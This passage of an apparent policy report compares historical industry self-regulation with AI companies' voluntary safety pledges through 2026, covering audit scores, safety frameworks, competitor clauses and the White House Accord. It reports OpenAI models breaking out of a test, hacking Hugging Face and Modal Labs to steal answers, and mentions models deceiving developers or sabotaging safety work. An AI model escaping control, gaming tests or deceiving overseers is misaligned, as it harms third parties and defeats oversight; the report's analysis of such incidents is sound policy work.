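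The same companies that inspected one another in earnest also pressed the NRC for lighter treatment. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the US government watchdog POGO, quotes an NRC chief who complained in 1987 that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure". By this account, the NRC had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. If that is right, INPO mattered all the more, because little else would have kept a careless operator from causing an accident.

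The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of INPO's power over a member that ignored it. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems, and a year later INPO concluded that performance was still getting worse. During 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the agency did not charge the company with a violation.

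On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both working reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Three Mile Island Alert records that INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed a major breakdown in its management. The company replaced its chairman and president the next year.

INPO knew exactly what was wrong at Philadelphia Electric, but its private criticism had failed for more than two years. It could embarrass a company in front of its peers, but only the NRC could stop a company from selling electricity, and the NRC was slow to use that power. Philadelphia Electric replaced its top management only after its reactors were idle and its own industry had condemned it.

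INPO still exists, and Rees describes an extraordinary transformation in how the industry runs its plants. Researchers can't easily tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and because the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979.

The absence of another meltdown is also weaker evidence than it seems. POGO's report quotes a statement that the NRC put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. Even if that risk had never fallen, there would have been roughly a 35% chance of no severe accident in the thirty years since the report.

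### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that the bacteria might carry genes for drug resistance or cancer out of the laboratory. The National Academy of Sciences asked for advice, and in April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to prepare it. They published an open letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July.

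The group asked scientists everywhere to pause the most dangerous experiments, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting to decide what should happen next. The pause covered a few kinds of experiment and would last only until that meeting. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the pause was "universally observed".

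A laboratory that secretly broke the pause would hardly have announced it, so some breaches may have gone undetected. But academic biologists gain little from a discovery they don't publish, and publishing would have exposed the breach. Few scientists could do the work, and most of them knew one another. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model's capabilities without publishing how it trained or tested the model.

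The signatories also had other interests. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early experiment raised both safety fears and commercial hopes. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method of gene cloning, both signed Berg's letter. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on their method, and in 1976 Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech. The patent application did not break the pause because filing it required no forbidden experiment. It also did not weaken anyone else's reason to observe the pause, unlike a political campaign that makes a pledge less valuable to the other members.

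The pause ended as planned. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and other guests, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The new NIH committee met immediately afterwards, and in 1976 the NIH issued guidelines, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. Researchers who wanted NIH money had to follow them, but private companies that did not take the money did not. The NIH had leverage because most of the people doing the research depended on its funding. The leading AI companies, by contrast, raise their money from customers and investors.

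The biologists knew roughly when their pause would end, so there was some risk that they would cheat near the end, but they expected to go on seeking grants and jobs from one another for decades. They also lost only seven months of work. An open-ended pause might have taken far more, and it would be harder to persuade anyone to observe one for years.

### What the successes had in common

| | Climate law coalition | Banking alliance | Nuclear operators | Gene-splicing pause |
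|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of members | 32 | Nearly 150 | Every US operator | A small research field |
| Visibility of breaches | Public, but open to dispute | Partial, through banks' own reports | High for fellow members, low for the public | Probably high once a laboratory published |
| Sanctions | None in the pledge | Removal | Bad grades and dearer insurance | Damaged reputation, possible loss of funding |
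| Harm to all from one member's accident | Slight | Slight | Severe | Severe |
| Role of government | Threatened regulation, then stalled | US lawmakers attacked membership | Could shut a plant | Funded much of the research |

INPO held together without being small. Dozens of companies ran or were building nuclear plants when it began, so it had at least as many members as USCAP. Frequent inspection may make up for the difficulty of having many members, as it does in large cartels that survive because their members monitor one another through a trade association.

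The coalitions differed more in how exposed their members were to each other's accidents. A nuclear operator could lose its business because of another operator's mistake, and an outbreak from one laboratory would probably have brought strict laws for every biologist. But when ConocoPhillips campaigned against the climate bill, the other USCAP members could carry on much as before. Most of the damage from a bank's lending to polluters falls on people outside the alliance, and it arrives slowly.

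Sharing the risk is not enough, however. The chemical companies in Responsible Care shared a reputation, but they assessed their own performance and cleaned up no faster than companies outside the program. The nuclear operators had a similar motive to police one another, but they also had inspectors from outside the plant and a regulator that could close it.

Governments helped some of these coalitions and hurt others. The threat of EPA regulation helped bring companies into USCAP, and three of them left when the prospect of a new law faded. Politicians made it harder for the banks to keep their promise. The NRC and the NIH both wanted the self-regulators to succeed, and they could withhold licences and grants, respectively, from people who didn't cooperate.

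The AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 have one of the two advantages, since a disaster caused by one developer could hurt all the others, much as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear operator. But the companies did not give a common body the right to inspect them, and no agency could withdraw a licence from a company that ignored its promises. The auditors that signatories of the 2026 Accord have agreed to hire might provide some of this oversight, depending on whether they can see enough and what happens when they report a failure.

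These comparisons cannot establish a rule. The cases were chosen because their outcomes were already known and they illustrate a contrast, which makes it easy to find conditions that fit. The two successes share almost every favourable condition and the two failures lack most of them, so nobody can tell which condition caused the difference. Five conditions, each present or absent, allow 32 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four.

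Holding together also required different things of each coalition. The biologists had to stop a few experiments for seven months, INPO's members have had to admit inspectors for more than four decades, and USCAP's members needed to win 60 votes in a Senate they did not control. Some accounts of the successes also come from institutions with reason to present them favorably.

A fairer test would start with a list of industry pledges chosen without regard to how they ended, including those that lapsed so quietly that nobody wrote their history.

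## Whether AI companies kept their earlier joint pledges

Several groups have checked whether signatories kept their 2023 and 2024 AI pledges, mostly by reading what the companies chose to publish. By that measure, the largest developers kept most of their 2023 promises, while some other signatories kept few. The 2024 Seoul commitments have a worse record. Several companies never published the safety framework they had promised, and four of those that published one have since weakened their promise to pause development.

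### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by the end of 2024, including Apple, which joined late. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed by 31 December 2024 that it had done what the indicator described.

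Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. Since about half of the final answers were yes, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scoring therefore involved a good deal of judgement, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to the pledge's vague wording.

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The top six were all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

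The scoring itself produced about 3 of the 34 percentage points in that gap. One indicator gave a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Only seven of the 16 companies earned it, and six of them were the Forum's members. Much of the rest may come from differences in business. Some of the other signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to guard model weights had little to do with them.

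Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September, by 69% to 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited how the first group worked. Early joiners of the Climate Challenge also did better than late ones, but Delmas and Montes-Sancho could measure emissions over several years. Nobody gave the AI companies a comparable score before they signed, so the 2024 scores can't show whether the pledge changed their behavior.

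Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where eleven of them got zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir has zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. They scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no models that generate either and got full marks automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

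A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its model weights well and have good reason not to describe how. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, so they could stay silent without breaking the other seven.

Companies could also earn points fairly easily. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited any step that fitted a promise, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Under that rule, a company that kept a promise while funding a campaign against a law requiring the same thing would lose no points.

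### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which began on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, graded the sixteen original signatories at the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus, and six companies got an F. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The Midas Project also found all the risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

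The letter grades are one campaigning organisation's opinion, but anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluator METR, counted twelve companies with one in December 2025, including ten of the original Seoul signatories. The six original signatories without one were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none the following summer.

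This plainly breaks the most testable promise in the text, and the pledge set no penalty for breaking it. xAI did publish something on time, but it was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version came six months late.

### The 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

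| | White House pledge score, end of 2024 | Safety framework grade, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | did not sign | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | D- | D- |
| xAI | did not sign | D | F |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | F | F |

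Only a few of the indicators behind the overall grade concern joint pledges, so the grade does not measure compliance with them. Other indicators cover topics such as whistleblowing, military work and models' results on safety tests. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which none of these companies had promised to do.

The index is nevertheless the only one of these audits that considers lobbying. One indicator covers how a company has tried to influence safety laws through public statements, testimony and coalition membership, though its description does not mention campaign donations. The institute concluded that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring about safety than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation justified. It advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy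 positions with their safety commitments.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the graders are prominent voices on catastrophic AI risk. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release open weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks for safeguards, but not its lack of a published framework, since Meta published one while also releasing open weights.

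The institute acknowledges that it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful. A score based on documents can also miss security failures. The July index ranked OpenAI first in assessing risks. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test, reached the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. The index had noted a related weakness, since OpenAI had said that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. But none of the index's 37 indicators could show how secure the test environment was.

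### Disputes over what a framework requires

Companies usually interpret their own frameworks, which makes the conduct test hard to apply.

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and for the first time treated one of its models as "High" risk for cybersecurity. In the model's safety report, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but was activating the safeguards anyway. The Midas Project accused it of leaving out the safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety work.

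OpenAI replied that it needed those only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

The text gives some support to both sides. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes long-range autonomy in a table of capabilities that the company is still studying. The response listed in that row is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is rated High in any of the main risk categories. Because of where it appears, the requirement can be read as applying only to models with long-range autonomy, but its wording makes a High rating enough. *OpenAI rewrote its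 Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the new version, treats cybersecurity as a category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, which is closer to the watchdog's reading.

OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The company therefore wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the test that decided whether it applied. Its critics pointed out that it could have clarified the wording before the release.

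The Hugging Face break-in raised the more serious question of whether OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" level. Under the framework, OpenAI will halt further development when a model reaches that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way to reach it in cybersecurity is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target with only a general goal to work from. Several safety advocates told Fortune that the models appeared to have done this. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that OpenAI did not say whether it agreed. The head of the Midas Project, one of the critics, admitted that the definition left room for argument, because it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited were severe enough.

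The following month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that another model, Astra, might be at the Critical level. It had stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

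OpenAI lost time and money because of these measures, but they were not a complete halt, since smaller training runs continued. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. As of August 2026, it had not yet done so.

In Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project describes two more cases. Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no new risk evaluation, explaining that the upgrade ran on the older model and that it had done additional safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the upgrade had been running on a new model.

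xAI's framework set a number. The company would not release a model that lied at least half the time on a standard honesty test. A week after publishing the full version, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This is the clearest breach of the four cases, mainly because xAI had made the most precise promise. A company that wants to avoid such embarrassment has a reason to keep its thresholds vague.

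### Clauses that depend on competitors

Frameworks other than OpenAI's also have rival clauses, which tie a company's safeguards to those of its competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies took competitors' models into account in some way. Four of the policies work as follows.

| Policy | What a competitor has to do | What the company may then do | Limits |
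|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards in that area | Confirm the facts, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Google, September 2025 | Offer a similar model with weaker security | Protect its own model weights less strictly | Matching the security of similar models can be enough |
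| Meta, February 2025 | Release a model that already makes the catastrophe possible | Treat its own model as below the level at which it would stop development | The catastrophe must be possible without Meta's model |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

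OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. Before the 2025 update, the company had said it would not release anything above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025).

Meta's definition of a critical model has the largest effect. A model counts as critical only if a particular catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Once any competitor has released a model that could cause the same catastrophe, Meta's model can't meet the definition, and the promise to stop development no longer applies to it.

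The reasoning behind these clauses is that one company's safeguards achieve little if criminals can use a competitor's unprotected model instead. Suppose five companies each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a month and block 99% of them, so 50 get through. One then releases a model that blocks only 60%. If every criminal immediately switches to it, 2,000 of the 5,000 requests get through, and the other four companies could block only 65% without letting more requests through.

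Now suppose nobody switches, because people keep using the model they know. The weak model lets 400 requests through and the other four companies' models let through 40 combined, for a total of 440. If a second company lowers its safeguards to 65%, which is still "more protective" than the weakest, the total rises to 780. If all four do so, it reaches 1,800.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk should stop it from lowering its safeguards in this second case. But the company would have to estimate how many criminals would switch, and it would save money by concluding that most would. Williams and colleagues think that some wouldn't, since criminals may not know which model is the least protected or may find it hard to use. Criminals may also do more harm by combining two weak models than by using either alone.

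The argument is even weaker for accidents. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second careless chatbot still puts more users at risk. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

A company also needs facts about its competitor that it rarely has. It has to know how capable the competitor's model is, but companies can be unsure even about their own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model needed them. The company also has to know how good the competitor's safeguards are, and companies keep many of those private. A mistake about either could lead it to weaken its own protections in response to a danger that doesn't exist, and its competitors could then cite that decision when they weakened theirs.

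Williams and colleagues distinguish a sudden race to the bottom from a slower decline, in which each company accepts a small extra risk and nobody adds up the risks. The slower decline resembles the public goods games in which each player gave slightly less than the others.

No company is publicly known to have formally invoked a rival clause. OpenAI based its defense of the GPT-5.3-Codex release on its interpretation of its ordinary rules. When it restricted work on Astra, it tightened its safeguards without mentioning competitors' actions. In the other two cases, Google relied on earlier tests and xAI on an exemption for coding models.

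This is only weak evidence that the clauses have had no effect, because only OpenAI's policy, of the three current ones in the table, clearly requires the company to announce when it uses its clause. Google could match a competitor's weaker security, or Meta could decide that its model was not uniquely dangerous, without telling anyone. Even at OpenAI, the group that reviews safeguards before an ordinary release considers the risk from competitors' models, and the company has no separate duty to announce how this affects the review.

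The clauses spread quickly. Anthropic broadened a narrow emergency exception into a general one in October 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks that referred to other available models or tools in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause that April. The companies may have been reacting to one another, each unwilling to bind itself more tightly than the others. But the Seoul deadline also fell in February 2025, so several of them would have published something then anyway.

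### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had some of the firmest wording of any company's. Under it, if a model in training became capable enough to need stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would "pause training" until that security was ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pausing when it cannot meet its own safety thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic will now consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

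Gallagher quotes two explanations from inside Anthropic. Chief scientist Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a ruinous delay. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

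Karnofsky argues that if a test result can stop a company's business, the people running the test have a strong reason to find nothing, so a milder rule may lead to more honest testing. But Anthropic could also have reduced that pressure by letting an external evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Kaplan's argument is again the prisoner's dilemma, and it would be stronger if Anthropic had been the only company with conditions for halting development. METR compared the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 and found such conditions in eight, including those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. All of these companies had also signed the Seoul text, so a joint written promise to stop if the risks became too great already existed. Kaplan's explanation suggests that Anthropic did not expect the others to keep it.

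A pause that depends on competitors is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the Seoul text also lets companies change their approach if they explain why in public, which Anthropic did, so the change is better described as weakening the pledge than as breaking it. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. One reviewer blamed Anthropic in particular, saying that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

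In November 2026, signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February change. One signer was Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The institute's index had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier, but with a grade of C-plus, so the two verdicts are compatible.

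Besides its rank, Anthropic's defenders can point to its framework, which the index's reviewers judged the most detailed and which includes outside reviews of its risk reports. The company had also given up a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its models, because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company that only wanted a good reputation would have had little reason to lose that money. However, reviewers criticised its remaining military work, and none of this replaces a promise to stop.

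The critics' best point is that any competitor that wants to withdraw a promise to pause can now cite Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Such a promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before keeping it became hard.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the index, all of these proposals depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms they can verify. No company has offered to stop first, and none of the proposals defines what would start a pause or who would decide when to end it. OpenAI stopped part of its training in the summer of 2026 without such an agreement, but only for two weeks.

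## The joint pledges of 2026 and what signatories did around them

While OpenAI was pausing part of its training in the summer of 2026, people across the industry began to argue publicly that everyone might have to slow down. By December they had produced an open letter from employees, a round of endorsements between rival executives, the White House Accord and a proposal to limit how capable models may become. Only the Accord contains joint promises by several companies. Individual companies made the largest sacrifices on their own.

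### The employees' letter

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the models had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. The incident unsettled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of faster development. He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and later that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

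A week later, on 28 July, employees of several laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. It had 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The total had passed 1,200 by the next afternoon (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and was 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

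None of the signers promised to slow anything down. People could endorse the same request whether they thought the time to slow down had already come or might never come, and some signers added comments that disagreed with one another. OpenAI issued its own supporting statement, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic had already called in early June for companies to slow or suspend development.

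The letter also doesn't reliably show what the signers' employers wanted. Some Meta employees signed it, but by the autumn Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was arguing against any coordinated slowdown. Meta itself had signed the open-weights letter of 24 July, which asked Washington to avoid early restrictions on downloadable models. The two letters do not contradict each other, but a slowdown would be harder to enforce if the models that anyone can download and develop further were more capable.

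### What Amodei's rivals agreed to

On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make each model safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, not as a halt, The Business Times reported in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. He thought similar proposals made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. According to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, he now thought that an extra year or two before models reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent the time on safety work.

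The essay set out a three-part plan, and Anthropic committed on its own to the first part, which was to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. In a post reproduced in AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), Amodei explained that the evaluators could then check whether the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. He also wanted companies to agree on common safety standards and governments to cooperate, which Anthropic could not bring about alone.

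Altman wrote within hours that he agreed. He called the offer to evaluators a great idea and added "we will do the same", according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that rivals test one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but that the "details need working through". He connected the essay with his own July proposal for an industry-wide standards body to test the most advanced models.

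The four men agreed that AI was moving too fast but disagreed on who should supervise it. Amodei and Altman wanted evaluators inside each company, Musk wanted competitors to review each other, and Hassabis wanted a new institution. Only Amodei and Altman promised to do anything, and Altman's promise concerned access for evaluators. None of the four said how much his company would slow down.

Endorsements like these require almost no sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pacing only if each prefers it to a race, and a friendly post does not show that a company has that preference. It is also unclear whether competition authorities would let companies coordinate their speed. The OpenAI and Google executives who welcomed the essay were not the ones who signed the Accord seventeen days later, when Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI and Sundar Pichai for Google.

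Still, the September posts include an example of one company influencing another for the better. One company raised its standards, and its closest rival matched the offer the same day.

### Who wrote the Accord

The Accord began with Zuckerberg, who discussed concerns over AI regulation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, when they sat together at a White House dinner for the Chinese president on 24 September, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who helped gather support, and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with President Trump on 29 September. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that five people familiar with the meeting confirmed this account to Politico, and that two of them said Huang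 and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

A month earlier, in an August call with Trump, Zuckerberg had opposed a proposal for a stronger arrangement, an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the non-profit that polices American stockbrokers. The Vietnamese outlet 24h reported this in *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, citing Politico. He also held that each laboratory should set its own pace.

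The resulting document is a single page of about 300 words. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats in particular, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
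2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what does not.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". They wrote that turning the four steps into law might make sense over time, and that they were committed to the steps with or without a law.

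The layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts, in which managers run the controls, internal and external auditors test them, and a board committee reads the results. Financial auditors, however, work to common standards, and regulators can punish a company that misreports. The Accord sets no penalties and originally had no dates. It does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, and NDTV Profit noted that it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the published text contains no promise to share their findings with anyone else.

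A company could therefore choose an undemanding auditor, agree with it on a narrow set of questions and keep the results private without breaking its word, though this doesn't mean any of the six will. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that the companies were already taking some of the pledged steps, or had previously promised to. The Accord requires little new of those companies, which limits how much of their later good conduct can be attributed to it.

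Several people at the lunch did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The missing signatures from Microsoft and Amazon are the most surprising, because both companies signed the first White House pledge in 2023, along with five others, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Zuckerberg nonetheless wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed.

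### Six signatures and several aims

The signatories had publicly taken quite different positions in the weeks before the lunch.

| Company | Signed by | What its leaders had said they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Slower gains in capability, and evaluators inside every company |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | Sam Altman agreed with Amodei on both points |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Musk agreed with Amodei, and wanted rivals to test one another's models |
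| Google | Sundar Pichai | Demis Hassabis wanted a standards body and thought Amodei's plan needed more work |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Each laboratory should set its own pace, without an independent regulator |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Rapid development, with no pause |

Days before signing, Huang said that the United States "should go as fast as we can". He could still sign in good faith because the Accord does not mention speed. Its opening principle makes every company responsible for "its own technology", and the four layers apply to whatever a company decides to build. A signatory could train twice as many models next year, each more capable than the last, and meet every commitment as long as it kept its controls, team, auditor and committee in place.

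The 2026 pledge closest to a limit on releases is the promise to identify problems and fix them promptly. But the signatories did not promise to withhold a model during repairs, which might take months if an auditor found a serious fault. All six had made a promise of that kind in the Seoul commitments, so the 2026 text is weaker on that point. It is firmer about outside scrutiny, which the Seoul text left to each company.

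Huang's and Amodei's differing aims did little damage to the Accord because its text did not address the question that divided them. For the same reason, Amodei's main request, a slower pace, was unsuccessful. The document is much closer to Zuckerberg's position that each laboratory should choose its own speed.

Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme would predict a text like this, and the third layer supports that reading. On 12 September Amodei and Altman had both promised evaluators employee-level access. The Accord calls for an auditor but specifies no level of access, so it promises less than what two of its six members had already offered. But it also commits Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had rejected a coordinated slowdown, to letting an outsider assess their controls. Amodei may reasonably have thought it was worth accepting a weaker promise to get all six companies to make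 it.

Accounts of the lunch conflict. The Wall Street Journal described a bitter argument in which Huang and Zuckerberg led the criticism of Amodei, according to the Swedish report *Techmiljardärerna rök ihop om AI bakom Vita husets stängda dörrar* in Dagens PS. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, called it one of the most constructive and collegial industry meetings he had seen. The same report describes Clayton as Trump's choice to lead AI policy, which gave him an interest in presenting the industry as united. Both descriptions could be fair if the executives argued about speed and then agreed on a text that did not mention it. The Straits Times' *How seating at Trump’s AI luncheon reveals who has the President’s ear* reported that Huang and Musk sat on either side of the president, with Amodei near the far end of a table for 34.

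### Whether the Accord serves as a shield

Trump presented the Accord as a substitute for compulsion. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, and he called the document "morally binding". Two weeks earlier he had dismissed fears about AI as the latest hoax, and Vice President JD Vance had warned that calls for regulation might be a Trojan horse for the companies that would profit from it. Basu summed up the deal as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

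The president's remarks on the day of signing come close to meeting the shield test. The case against Zuckerberg is more circumstantial. He argued against a regulator in August, discussed regulation with the Speaker in September and then drafted a voluntary text within days. But that text explicitly allows for later legislation, and he told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

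The Accord also probably did not prevent any particular law. Trump favoured light regulation before the Accord existed, so it may have given him a better argument for a decision he had already made. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when models had just been hacking other companies.

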